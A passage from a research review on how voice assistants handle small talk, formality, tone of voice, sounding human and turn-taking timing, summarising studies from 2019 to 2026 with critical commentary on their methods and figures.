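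The dialogues conflict with earlier research on opinions from assistants. Thirty-nine per cent of participants had the assistant express an opinion, although several people in the 2019 comparison of Siri, Alexa and a human had disliked Alexa's stated tastes. Völkel and colleagues suggest that people will accept opinions from an assistant they imagine to be competent, and note that most participants did not connect their assistant with a particular company. Many of the opinions were also about the user's situation, such as whether the music would annoy the neighbours, rather than the assistant's own tastes.

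Inventing a conversation with an assistant is different from having one. One participant wrote a scene in which the assistant guesses that the user is cooking for a date and tells him to be "a lot cooler". The scene is fun to write and read, but such banter could become tiresome every evening. Writers also control the timing and both speakers' moods, so the assistant never jokes when the user is in a hurry.

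Völkel and colleagues also gave participants a personality questionnaire and found no significant link between any trait and the chit-chat they wrote. The REA experiments had suggested that extroverts want more small talk from machines, so extroverts should have written more of it. Participants clearly differed in how sociable they wanted an assistant to be, but their questionnaire results did not predict these differences.

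### Joining in when a machine starts

Language models can talk about any subject, but the earlier ones were poor at small talk. In *More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024), three volunteers held 150 casual text conversations with GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. Two raters scored every turn from 1 (very concise) to 5 (very wordy), and the models averaged 4.55, compared with 1.23 for the volunteers. The models also gave information and offered help, which the volunteers almost never did. After one model invited further questions and wished the user "a fantastic weekend", the volunteer didn't know how to continue. The 2019 complaint about answers that end a conversation applied here too, although the reply was long and friendly.

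The researchers then had a second model check each reply for length, tone, detail and relevance, and tell the first model what to correct. Twenty-five people talked to a small robot with and without this check. Twenty-one were dissatisfied with the unchecked version, which one described as "like speaking to a wall". Twenty-three praised the checked version, using words such as "relevant" or "natural". These scores are out of date because current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, but the fault came from training a system to be helpful, and greater capability does not automatically correct it.

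People rarely start small talk with a chatbot. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) examined 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, all taken from conversations that users had shared. Only 23 of the 2023 prompts and 16 of the 2025 prompts were phatic (social rather than informational), and these were mostly greetings, thanks and farewells in exchanges about something else. The difference between the two years could easily be chance. These prompts were typed, and people may be chattier aloud. Bickmore and Cassell report more social talk with August, an animated information kiosk from the late 1990s that people spoke to, where about a third of more than 10,000 recorded utterances were social. Visitors may well have been playing with the animated character, whereas most people who open ChatGPT have a request in mind.

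People do make small talk when a machine starts it. Pineda, Brown and Huang (2025), in *See You Later, Alligator*, had 58 people build a structure out of plastic pipes while asking a robot arm for the parts. The robot only confirmed requests for half of them, but with the rest it also made small talk, using GPT-4o and a subject the participant had said they liked, such as travel or music. All 29 people in the small-talk group answered, and they responded to 87 per cent of the robot's questions. Most kept chatting after asking for the last pipe. Nobody in the other group tried to chat with the robot, so people who never start small talk with a machine may still be willing to join in.

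Participants reported much more rapport with the talkative robot, but the other robot hardly spoke, so the comparison does not show how good the small talk was. The task took longer with small talk because of idle time, not because people worked more slowly. Participants with the talkative robot were not significantly less bored or more eager to work with it again.

The high response rate partly reflects politeness. One participant said of the robot's questions at the end, "I feel bad stopping it since the task was done." Another wanted to finish but kept answering. Novelty also contributed, as one person kept talking because this might be their last chance to talk to a robot. Most participants were students or employees at an American university, and customs differ between countries. The paper notes that people in Germany often take "How are you?" as a real question.

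What a machine talks about also matters. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (Pineda, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatty versions of the robot arm while 50 people sorted pipe fittings beside it. One version kept personal details to a minimum, and the other added invented experiences of its own. Between people, one speaker's disclosure tends to draw out the other's, but participants reported telling the more reserved robot more about themselves, and felt that they worked better with it as a team. That robot also spoke less (about 610 words against 745), which may partly explain these results. The differences come from statistical models that adjusted for participants' age, gender and previous experience, and they varied with experience of working with robots, so they need repeating. They are consistent with the earlier complaints about Alexa's favourite songs.

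### Small talk that gets in the way

Small talk can also make people less satisfied with a machine. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people read scripted dialogues between a customer and a company's AI representative. Adding small talk lowered satisfaction by about 0.6 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second. Readers found the dialogues with small talk more unexpected and more awkward, and the awkwardness accounted for much of the drop. In the third experiment, participants could award the representative up to ten points, and they gave it an average of 5.40 when it had made small talk and 6.03 when it had not.

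The fourth experiment compared small talk related to the purchase with small talk about something else. In a coffee machine shop, for instance, the representative might ask how the customer likes their coffee (related) or talk about the flu season (unrelated). Satisfaction averaged 4.92 with related small talk and 3.69 with unrelated. The experiment had no version without small talk, so it did not test whether related small talk is better than none.

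None of the four experiments had a human representative for comparison, so participants may have disliked small talk from a machine in particular, or from anyone trying to sell them something. They also only read the dialogues, so they experienced neither the pleasure of a quick exchange nor the awkwardness of having to answer.

The robot arm and the sales representative had opposite effects, and the situation probably explains much of the difference. People assembling pipes had a dull job that left their attention free, much like the manual workers Malinowski described. Customers wanted to finish a purchase, and every extra remark delayed them. Someone asking an assistant for a timer or a weather forecast is usually more like the customers. Someone cooking may be more like the pipe assemblers, and the cooking scenario did attract the most chit-chat in Völkel and colleagues' study.

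An assistant can be friendly without making small talk. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had people find their way around a map with help from a chatbot that was either friendly and supportive or direct. The friendly version made users more satisfied with the communication, and they succeeded at the task more often. It expressed friendliness in the way it gave help, without adding extra conversation.

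### Leaving small talk out of Alexa+

The personality styles in Alexa+ let customers make some of these choices themselves. Amazon promises "no small talk, no extra conversation" in the Brief style, and describes Sweet as "your biggest cheerleader". Sassy, added later, offers sarcasm and censored swearing. When someone asks how it is going, Brief may reply "All systems operational", according to GeekWire. In 2019 people had complained that Alexa's answers ended the conversation, but by 2026 GeekWire's reporter welcomed Brief as relief from Alexa's "constant chatter".

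Alexa's styles are consistent with the evidence that people differ in how much sociability they want, but the style is set for each device rather than each person. Someone who lives alone can choose the brief style in the kitchen and the sweet one in the bedroom, which suits a preference that changes with the situation. A family that shares one speaker has to agree on a style or keep switching.

The Brief style does not prove that users dislike small talk. Amazon says it introduced Brief because customers asked for "shorter, more direct responses". People who send requests to a company are not a random sample of its users, and these customers may not have had small talk in mind. Someone can want a one-line weather forecast and still like being asked about their day. Brief removes long answers and small talk and also reduces the humour, so a customer who likes it may not want all of these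 changes.

Amazon's announcement doesn't report how many people chose each style or how long they kept it. Those figures would be of limited use, because Alexa's original personality remains available and many owners never look at the settings. To isolate the effect of small talk, Amazon would have to assign it at random to some customers for several weeks, while keeping the length and tone of Alexa's other replies the same.

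## Formal wording, tone of voice and sounding human

An assistant can sound stiff even when it is just giving the weather forecast, with no small talk. The people who compared Siri, Alexa and a human in 2019 called the assistants formal partly because they spoke in full, polite, cautious sentences, and cold partly because their voices were flat. Together, the wording and delivery make an assistant sound as if it were reading aloud.

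### One answer in two styles

Suppose that a driver asks whether to take the motorway or the coast road. A stiff assistant might reply:

> That is an excellent question. The coastal route offers superior views. However, it requires an additional forty minutes of travel.

A friend in the passenger seat might say:

> Oh, well, the coast road's much prettier, I think. It'll take you, um, maybe forty minutes longer, though.

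Both replies contain the same two facts and the same number of words, counting "road's" and "it'll" as two words each. The friend hedges ("I think", "maybe"), hesitates, and adds "though" to the end of a loose sentence. The assistant is exact, joins its sentences with "however", and begins with an unnecessary compliment. It also uses nouns where verbs would do, so a drive that "takes" longer becomes one that "requires" extra "minutes of travel".

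Chin, Desai and colleagues (2023), in *Like My Aunt Dorothy*, a study of formal and informal assistants, describe a simple measure of this difference devised by Francis Heylighen. Formal language has more nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and informal language has more pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. With each expressed as a percentage of all the words, the score is

F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2.

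Of the assistant's 20 words, 13 belong to the formal classes and 6 to the informal ones, so F = (65 − 30 + 100) / 2 = 67.5. The friend uses 5 formal and 14 informal words, so F = (25 − 70 + 100) / 2 = 27.5. "Forty" belongs to neither group. The example shows that a reply can be formal without using difficult words, but twenty words are far too few for a reliable score, and Chin and colleagues point out that the measure ignores sentence structure and the purpose of the talk.

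Language models tend to use formal wording even in roles that don't call for it. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared people using an assistant with language models playing such users. The models were always polite and mostly formal, while the real users spoke formally about half the time. Someone asking for help with a trip has no reason to talk like customer service staff, so the models seem to have kept an assistant's style while playing the user.

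The compliment at the start of the stiff reply is a separate fault. In their listening test, Li and colleagues found that voice systems agreed, apologised and gave thanks far more than people do. For example, when a speaker mentions plans to spend five days travelling round Korea, a system may answer "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!" The wording is informal, but the answer sounds mechanical because the enthusiasm is out of proportion to the news, and listeners who hear the same praise for every plan learn that it is meaningless.

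Giving an assistant too little personality also seems to make people rate it lower. In *Vibe Check* (2025), 150 people planned a trip with an assistant that expressed its personality weakly, moderately or strongly. They rated the moderate version highest for likeability, trust, enjoyment and how human it seemed, and both extremes significantly lower. The experiment varied personality in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of praise, but the result resembles the finding that raising a chatbot's warmth from moderate to maximal added little.

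### Reading a sentence and meaning it

Wording that a friend would use can still sound mechanical if the stress is wrong. Suppose someone asks whether a museum opens at nine on Sunday, and the answer is "It opens at ten on Sunday." A person will stress "ten", because that word corrects the mistake. A voice that stresses every word equally sounds like a station announcement. Stressing "Sunday" is worse, because it suggests that the museum opens at a different time on some other day.

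A speech synthesiser that receives only the text of an answer lacks the context to determine which word matters. Iribe and Kumar (2025), in *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice*, call this the one-to-many problem, because a sentence can be said in countless acceptable ways but only some fit a given moment. Their company, Sesame, built a speech model that uses the earlier conversation, and had 80 people compare its output with recordings of human speakers. When listeners heard clips on their own and chose the one that felt more like human speech, they showed no clear preference. When they first heard the previous 90 seconds of conversation and chose the more appropriate continuation, they consistently favoured the human recording.

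The two rounds differed in both the question and the context, so it is unclear which one changed the result. Either way, a synthetic voice can sound human for one sentence and still sound wrong for the conversation. This may be why short product demonstrations often impress people more than the product does later.

### A Turing test for speech

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell it from a human in conversation. Li and colleagues applied the idea to nine speech-to-speech systems. In a recording studio, 28 speakers from ten countries and regions talked to the systems about everyday subjects, using the same opening lines for each system, such as "Mom, I only scored 60 in my math exam." Listeners then judged the recordings in an online game.

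The test also included scripted dialogues with conversational wording, spoken entirely by synthetic voices. Some scripts were real conversations that ChatGPT had lightly reworked, and others were written by GPT-4o with instructions to add words such as "um" and "you know".

The table gives the percentage of trials in which listeners judged the speaker to be human. A dash means the system or voice was not included for that language.

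| Speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 86.7 | 70.0 |
| Scripted dialogue, Nari voices | 37.8 | – |
| Scripted dialogue, Spark voices | 25.6 | 36.6 |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 30.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o | 25.9 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.9 | – |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 13.3 |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 | 6.7 | 16.4 |
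| iFLYTEK-Spark | – | 14.0 |

Listeners judged the systems to be human in 7 to 31 per cent of trials, far less often than they did real people and well below the 50 per cent pass mark that Li and colleagues set. That mark is somewhat arbitrary. Listeners mistook nearly a third of the real Chinese speakers for machines, so a perfect imitation of those speakers would have scored 70 per cent. The real speakers may have sounded unusually tidy, because Li and colleagues had removed many dialogues with interruptions.

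The English figures are less reliable than the Chinese ones. Listeners recognised real people 70.3 per cent of the time across both languages. This average is so close to the Chinese figure that nearly all those judgements must have been about Chinese dialogues, so the 87 per cent for English is based on very few. The range of 7 to 31 per cent for the systems also comes from the English dialogues. In Chinese the range was only 10 to 23 per cent, and the systems ranked differently. Kimi was the most convincing in English but the second least convincing in Chinese.

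The scripted dialogues help to separate the effects of wording and voice. In Chinese, real people scored 70 per cent, conversational scripts in Spark's synthetic voices scored 37, and the eight speech-to-speech systems averaged 16. Even with good conversational lines, the synthetic voices scored about 33 points below real people, and the systems scored about 20 points lower still. This division is rough, because the systems had their own voices, which may have been better or worse than Spark's. Still, it suggests that formal wording and an artificial voice each lowered scores substantially, and that a better synthesiser alone would not have closed the gap.

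### Eighteen signs of a machine

Li and colleagues had raters score each dialogue on 18 qualities to find out which ones revealed that the systems were machines. Five speech experts drew up the list with suggestions from GPT-4o and refined it using earlier research, including the 2019 interviews about Siri and Alexa, which they cite for written style.

| Quality | Sounds like a machine | Sounds like a person |
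|---|---|---|
| **Content and habits of speech** | | |
| Memory | forgets key facts and doesn't notice | remembers, or asks when confused |
| Logic | jumps or contradicts itself | moves naturally from point to point |
| Pronunciation | gets words wrong | gets them right |
| Mixing languages | mixes them without reason | switches smoothly where it fits |
| Imprecision | always exact and certain | hedges and corrects itself |
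| Fillers | few, or in odd places | "um" and "like" while thinking |
| Implied meaning | literal | uses metaphor and hints |
| **Delivery** | | |
| Rhythm | no pauses, or mechanical ones | changes speed, sometimes hesitates |
| Intonation | flat or unnatural | pitch rises and falls naturally |
| Stress | missing or on the wrong word | on the words that matter |
| Other vocal sounds | mechanical or out of place | fitting, and expressive |
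| **Traces of a body** | | |
| Small noises | speech too clean | breath and saliva |
| Unsteadiness | every sound too clear | some slurring or trembling |
| Accent | stiff | a natural regional accent |
| **Persona** | | |
| Flattery | agrees, thanks and apologises too much | agrees when there is reason to |
| Written style | formal, well structured, full of lists | loose and varied |
| **Emotion** | | |
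| In the words | doesn't match human feeling | feels authentic |
| In the voice | conflicts with the words | supports the words |

The systems scored close to human level on memory, logic and pronunciation, but much worse on rhythm, intonation, stress, fillers and hedges. Their words conveyed emotion less convincingly than people's did, and their voices did so even less convincingly. Raters also found them flattering and formal. Losing track of the conversation, an older complaint about assistants, therefore no longer explained why people recognised the machine, at least in dialogues of less than a minute.

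Several of the "human" qualities in the table are usually faults in other settings. Slurred words and saliva noises are faults in voice acting, and "probably" is unhelpful when someone asks an assistant for a train time. A company that makes its assistant clearer, more exact and more consistent may therefore make it sound less human.

The raters, 36 graduate students in AI, did not know which speakers were machines, but three experts who did know then checked the ratings and changed 29 per cent of them, by about two points on the five-point scale. This weakens the scores, because someone who knows that a voice is synthetic may well hear a flatness that the students missed. The experts changed even more of the ratings for emotion in the words (35 per cent) and imprecision (33 per cent). The finding about memory and logic is safer, because knowing which speakers were machines would have tempted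 the experts to lower the machines' scores, and those scores stayed high. The list also has no entry for the timing of replies, which Li and colleagues had evened out in the recordings.

People did not use all the clues they heard. They judged 73 per cent of the dialogues correctly, whereas a program that Li and colleagues trained on the corrected ratings got 96 per cent right. Even so, the signs that matter for an assistant's manner are the ones people notice.

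### Adding "um"

Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, tested whether an assistant seems more human when it says "uh" and "um", since raters took such fillers as a sign of a human speaker. People and a speech agent played a game in which they took turns describing pictures for each other to find. The agent's voice came from recordings of spontaneous Irish speech. It named the pictures fluently for some participants and hesitated first for the others. Participants filled in the Partner Modelling Questionnaire before and after.

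Among the 56 people analysed, hesitation made no reliable difference to how human-like or flexible the agent seemed. But ratings of the fluent agent's competence dropped significantly during the game, while those of the hesitant agent barely changed. Perhaps a pause before naming a picture suggested that the agent was choosing a word with care, though the experiment did not test this.

The agent had little chance to seem human in any case, because it named simple objects and never responded to anything personal. An "um" can also prepare a listener for bad news, but it has no such use before "hammer". Fillers probably help only when they signal something real about the sentence to come, and the table above lists badly placed ones as a sign of a machine.

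### Text, faces and newer systems

Language models pass for human much more easily in text than in speech. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, models also passed in 15-minute conversations.

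These percentages are not on the same scale as those for speech. Jones and Bergen's judges had to pick one of two partners, so a program indistinguishable from a person would score 50 per cent, while Li and colleagues' listeners judged one recording at a time. The contrast is still large, which fits the finding that what the systems said was no longer the main problem. It also shows that instructions can change the default formal style. However, the speech-to-speech systems had similar instructions in some of their dialogues and still failed.

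All nine of those systems date from 2024 or 2025, before GPT-Live and Siri AI. The best evidence of what has changed since then comes from video. Tavus' *Griffin*, an announcement from October 1, 2026, introduces a model that produces speech, facial expressions and gestures together, and listens while it talks. After a one-minute video call, 48 per cent of participants believed they had spoken to a real person. Tavus says they had not known what they were talking to. 张 (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, puts this at 26 of 54 people, compared with 2.4 per cent for the company's previous system.

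With 54 participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 61 per cent. The figure would also be easier to interpret alongside the rate for real people on the same kind of call, since Li and colleagues' listeners doubted many real speakers. But even the lower end of the range is above any rate the 2025 systems achieved in recordings, and these participants were in a live conversation, where bad timing would have counted against the model. A face gives people more to judge but may also distract them from the voice, so we can't tell from this result how Griffin would do by telephone.

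张 reports that Tavus has limited Griffin to a small group of testers because people so easily mistake it for a human, and that the company is working on a feature that makes it disclose what it is. The 2025 results therefore no longer show the limit of what the technology can do, though they may still describe many of the voices people hear at home.

### Sounding human and being pleasant to talk to

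All these tests treat resemblance to a person as the goal. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) separately measured whom people would rather talk to. They had six commercial speech synthesisers speak the words of 120 replies that actors had improvised as customer-service staff. Listeners heard the customer's last remark over a simulated telephone line, followed by two versions of the reply. Half the listeners were asked which version sounded more like a real person, and the other half were asked which they would prefer to talk to.

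When listeners compared a synthetic voice with the actor's own recording, they chose the synthetic voice as sounding more human in 19 per cent of trials and as the one they would rather talk to in 36 per cent. They preferred Cartesia, the most popular system, in 49 per cent of trials, level with the actors, although they could still hear that it was less human.

Part of the rise from 19 to 36 per cent may reflect indifference. Listeners had to choose, and those who could hear which voice was real but didn't mind which one answered the telephone would pick roughly at random, pulling the result towards 50 per cent. But indifference can't explain how the synthetic voices did against one another. Rime's voices had a 68 per cent chance of beating an average system on sounding human, but only a 49 per cent chance on preference, while Google's rose from 33 to 49 per cent. Indifference alone would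 have moved every system closer to 50 per cent without changing their order. Girard and colleagues tested this explanation and ruled it out.

The two questions can have different answers because a person can sound entirely human and still be unpleasant to talk to. Girard and colleagues give the example of a customer-service worker who sounds bored or curt. A bored tone may convince a caller that the worker is a real person, but a caller with a lost suitcase would rather talk to somebody who sounds interested. People want different things from a voice depending on what it is used for, and few uses call for every human trait.

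For both preference and humanness, listeners tended to choose the faster voice and the one with fewer pauses between clauses. Pausing at every comma is typical of careful reading, which may be why it counted against a voice. Greater variation in pitch was associated significantly more strongly with preference than with sounding human. Lively intonation seems to have made a voice more appealing without making it sound much more human. These are correlations between clips, so they don't prove that speeding a voice up or widening its pitch range would improve it.

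A voice or figure can also seem more human without becoming more appealing. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared ways for an agent in virtual reality to cover its delays. People rated the agent as more humanlike when it filled the time with behaviour than when it displayed a symbol, but they did not like it significantly more or feel significantly more willing to interact with it. In the questionnaire data on speech systems, liking was also much more closely associated with competence than with human-likeness.

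Girard and colleagues' comparison favoured the synthesisers in one respect. They spoke words that people had improvised, so none of the voices had to say formal phrases such as "excellent question" or "additional forty minutes of travel". The gap between synthesisers and actors might be wider for an assistant that writes its own replies. The synthesisers were also at a disadvantage, because they received no information about the conversation and could not adapt their delivery to the customer's remark.

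The choice of voice mattered almost as much as the choice of company. Each system supplied eight voices, and the voices within one system varied about three-quarters as much as the systems did. An experiment that uses a single voice from each product therefore partly tests those particular voices. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, which describes a benchmark with 48,000 human ratings of speech-to-speech systems, adds that the leading systems are now good at different things, such as accuracy or expressiveness, so a single ranking of how human they are would hide these differences.

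Automatic scores cannot replace listeners' judgments. Girard and colleagues tested three programs of the kind developers often use to predict how natural people will find a voice. All three rated the real actors below every synthetic system. With two of them, voices that scored higher were less likely to sound human, and none of the three reliably predicted preference. Tuning a voice to raise these scores could therefore make it sound less human without making it more pleasant to talk to.

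### Formal and informal assistants in later life

Nearly all the participants in the 2019 comparison were young, and people who grew up with more formal manners might not share their dislike of formality. Chin and colleagues tested 34 people aged 50 to 64 and 24 aged 65 to 80 in a mock smart home. Each spent about an hour alone in a room with a smart speaker that guided them through some games and asked how the games had gone. A researcher next door chose the replies from a script, and the same synthetic voice read them all aloud, so only the wording differed between the two styles.

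In the formal style, the assistant referred to itself by its name, RAVA, and greeted participants with "RAVA is pleased to make your acquaintance." In the informal style, it used "I" and "we" and greeted them with "Nice, I am excited to meet you." After the games, participants in the formal group heard "Thank you for your participation in this study" and those in the informal group heard "Thanks for participating."

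The two styles did not differ significantly in how likeable, intelligent or trustworthy people found the assistant. Among those under 65, style also did not affect whether they wanted to keep using it. The older group were much more willing to continue with the informal version, especially if they scored low on agreeableness, a trait that includes being friendly and accommodating. Chin and colleagues suggest that agreeable older people try to be nice to an assistant, which might explain why its manner affected their answers less.

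Participants also completed the sentence "RAVA is like a …". The older group tended to compare the formal assistant to professionals, such as a librarian or teacher, and the informal one to people close to them. One likened it to "my big brother who always listens to me", and another to the aunt in the paper's title. Both styles used the same voice, so the change of wording was apparently enough to make some older people compare the assistant to family. The younger group's comparisons hardly depended on the style.

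Each style had only about a dozen older participants, so the result needs repeating before anyone designs a product around it. The styles also differed in more than formality. The formal assistant called itself "RAVA", which is odd because librarians don't speak that way, and the informal one's "I am excited to meet you" is warmer as well as more casual. In a separate check, 145 people rated recordings of the formal style at 5.27 on a scale from 1 (informal) to 7 (formal), and the informal style at 3.99, almost at the midpoint. The older participants preferred ordinary polite English to something stiffer, but the experiment did not test slang or fillers such as "um".

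Chin and colleagues review earlier research in which formality was sometimes an advantage. Users called an informal chatbot "friendly" and "warm" and a formal one "boring", but in another study people trusted formal chatbots more with sensitive personal information. In a small study of assistants for self-driving cars, the 18 participants responded better to the formal ones. People may want an informal assistant for an evening at home and a formal one for a question about a bank account.

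## Turn-taking: when the assistant speaks and when it stays silent

A reply can have the right wording and tone and still come at the wrong moment. Li and colleagues' listening test could not detect bad timing, because they had evened out the silences between speakers. In live conversation, the virtual counsellor that acknowledged people's feelings still seemed unresponsive when it cut them off while they were thinking.

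### The rules people follow

In 1974 Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson set out the rules by which people decide who speaks next. They described a turn as made up of units, such as words, phrases or clauses, each of which could be a complete turn. Whether a unit counts as complete depends on what came before. For example, "Tomorrow" is a whole turn after "When will you leave?" but would be puzzling after most other remarks.

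At the end of each unit, the speaker can change. If the current speaker has chosen someone, for instance by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to go next. If the speaker hasn't chosen anyone, whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the current speaker may carry on.

Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) stress in *Everything Counts* that these turn-taking rules are norms, so nobody could establish them by counting what people do most of the time. People use them to work out who should be talking, and they notice when someone breaks them. Someone who interrupts may apologise, and someone who leaves a question unanswered seems to owe an explanation.

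None of the rules makes silence the end of a turn. A customer might order "a burger", pause, add "with some fries", pause again and add "and a milkshake". The order could have ended at either pause. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (Skantze and Irfan, 2025) uses a sentence like this to show that words alone may not reveal whether a speaker has finished. The person taking the order also has to listen to the customer's voice and, if they are face to face, can watch the customer's eyes and hands.

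### How people reply in 200 milliseconds

The response gap is the silence between the end of one speaker's turn and the start of the other's. *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023), a review of research on the subject, reports that the gap between people is typically about 200 milliseconds. In a much-cited study of ten languages, Stivers and others measured the gaps between yes/no questions and their answers and found medians between 0 and 300 milliseconds. Two people talk at once less than 5 per cent of the time. Turn-taking works just as well when the speakers can't see each other, so a voice assistant's lack of a face doesn't explain poor timing.

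People cannot prepare even one word in 200 milliseconds. In laboratory experiments, they need 600 to 800 milliseconds to name a drawing of a common object, and often a second or more to prepare a simple sentence. Someone who gives a one-word answer 200 milliseconds after a question must have started planning it roughly half a second before the question ended.

Meyer describes a model by Levinson and Torreira that explains how listeners time their replies. The listener works out early what the speaker is doing (asking, requesting, complaining) and roughly what the turn is about, then starts to plan a reply while still listening. In a café, for example, hearing "What can…" is enough for most customers to get their order ready. The listener then holds the reply until the turn seems about to end, judging by cues such as a drop in pitch or a drawn-out last word.

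An experiment by Bögels, Magyari and Levinson supports the claim about early planning. They asked quiz questions in two versions, with the decisive clue either in the middle ("Which character, also called 007, appeared in the famous movies?") or at the end. People answered about 300 milliseconds sooner when the clue came early. But even then they took 650 milliseconds on average, so the quiz did not fully reproduce the speed of ordinary talk.

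People don't always plan as early as they could. In another experiment, participants took turns with a partner to describe sets of four objects, and usually began to prepare only when the partner was about to name the last object. Planning a reply is slower and more prone to error while someone else is talking, so it makes sense to delay it during a long turn. A prompt reply therefore takes some effort and requires the speaker to have followed what the other person was saying.

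### Long gaps between strangers and friends

People who reply to each other quickly tend to feel more connected and enjoy the conversation more. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier research that also tested this by editing recordings. Listeners perceived more connection between two speakers when the researchers had shortened the gaps than when they had lengthened them. The words were the same, so the gaps must have influenced the listeners.

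Templeton and colleagues then studied gaps of more than two seconds, about eight times the average gap in their recordings. They had 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends talk for ten minutes about anything they liked. Each person then watched the recording alone and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt from moment to moment.

Strangers' sense of connection fell as they entered a long gap and kept falling after it, while friends' sense of connection rose as the gap approached. Friends had more long gaps than strangers did, and strangers who had more of them enjoyed the conversation less. Three research assistants, who did not know which pairs were friends, watched 100 clips and found the strangers' gaps more awkward, especially the longest ones.

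Much of the difference may come from what happened during the gaps. Templeton and colleagues counted any stretch without words as a gap, even if the two people were laughing or gesturing. Friends laughed more often during gaps, and strangers were more likely to change the subject afterwards. The friends seem to have still been interacting when they paused, while the strangers seem to have run out of things to say.

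Friends may laugh, smile or exchange glances during a silence. A smart speaker offers none of these cues, and its owner can't see whether it is preparing a reply. Long familiarity with the device might make the silence easier to bear, but it wouldn't supply the missing cues. The user may also wonder whether the device is still working. Earlier research on robots and virtual characters found that people sometimes take a long delay to mean that something has gone wrong.

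### The silence threshold

An assistant that waits for silence before replying uses a voice activity detector, a program that detects whether anyone is talking. The assistant treats the user's turn as over when the silence reaches a certain length, called the threshold.

Let θ be this threshold, and P the time that the software needs to produce a reply. The assistant then has two properties:

- it ends the turn at any pause longer than θ;
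- it replies θ + P after the user really has finished.

Lowering θ makes the assistant reply faster but also makes it mistake more pauses for the end of a turn. Suppose a speaker pauses for 500 milliseconds mid-sentence. The last column below assumes a processing time of 1.5 seconds, about what Skantze and Irfan report for the language model and speech synthesiser in their robot.

| Threshold (θ) | What happens at the 500 ms pause | Response gap with instant processing | Response gap with 1.5 s of processing |
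|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | the assistant ends the turn | 0.2 s | 1.7 s |
| 700 ms | the assistant waits | 0.7 s | 2.2 s |
| 1,000 ms | the assistant waits | 1.0 s | 2.5 s |

The assistant could reply as fast as a person with the 200-millisecond threshold if it needed no processing time, but it would cut this speaker off. The 700-millisecond threshold lets the speaker finish, but then every reply comes at least half a second later than a person's typically would, even to people who never pause.

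Processing time also makes the interruption worse. At the lowest threshold, the reply starts 1.7 seconds after the pause began, when the speaker has already been talking again for 1.2 seconds. The assistant talks over the rest of the sentence, and its reply addresses only the part before the pause.

No single pause threshold suits everyone, because people differ in how long they pause. Rudaz and colleagues cite work by Addlesee and Eshghi on making voice assistants easier to use for people with dementia. The assistant often started talking when users paused briefly mid-sentence, which frustrated them. The right threshold also depends on the request. "Set a timer for ten minutes" rarely contains a pause, so a long threshold only adds delay, but someone describing a difficult week may stop several times in one sentence.

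### How much delay people tolerate

Designers could choose a long threshold if slow replies did little harm. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to delay alone. Fifty-four people, mostly students, wore a virtual-reality headset and talked to nine characters in a shop, a hotel and a museum. A language model produced the characters' replies, which came after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds.

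Participants pressed a button when they had finished speaking, so a character could not mistake a pause for the end of a turn. While they waited for a reply, some characters did nothing, some displayed a loading icon with a sound, and others touched their chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see…".

When the characters did nothing during the wait, participants noticed each increase in delay. They found the slowest characters less engaging, less competent and more uncomfortable to talk to than the fastest, and were less willing to talk to them again. But none of these ratings differed reliably between 1.5 and 4.0 seconds, so participants seem to have noticed a four-second wait without judging the character much more harshly for it.

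They showed a stronger preference for speed when choosing favourites. Of the nine characters, 31 of the 54 people most liked one that had replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 least liked one that had taken 6.5 seconds. If delay had made no difference, about 18 people would have named a character from each delay group. Nearly half mentioned quick replies when explaining their favourite.

The spoken fillers and gestures made the two longer waits seem shorter, but did not reliably improve any other rating. The loading icon had no reliable effect. Even so, 35 participants said they would most like spoken fillers and gestures in future systems, and only seven preferred nothing during the wait. Fillers are useful because people can tell that the character has heard them, but they still have to wait for an answer.

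Even at the fastest setting, which was the system's limit, replies took about seven times as long to start as they typically do between people. The experiment therefore shows how people react to slow and very slow replies, but can't show whether cutting a one-second gap to a fifth of a second would make an assistant seem more attentive. The characters also had faces and bodies, so even the plain wait was less empty than a smart speaker's silence.

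### Predicting the end of a turn

A system can avoid the trade-off by working out whether a speaker has finished, instead of only measuring silence. Skantze and Irfan gave a robot two programs for this. One, TurnGPT, was trained on 385,000 written conversations and uses the speaker's words to estimate, after each word, the probability that the turn is over. It can recognise "I would like to order a" as unfinished but has no information about pitch or pauses.

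The other program, Voice Activity Projection, uses only the sound. Ten times a second, it takes the last 30 seconds of conversation and predicts who will be speaking in the next 0.6 seconds and in the 1.4 seconds after that. It was trained on about 1,000 hours of telephone calls between Americans.

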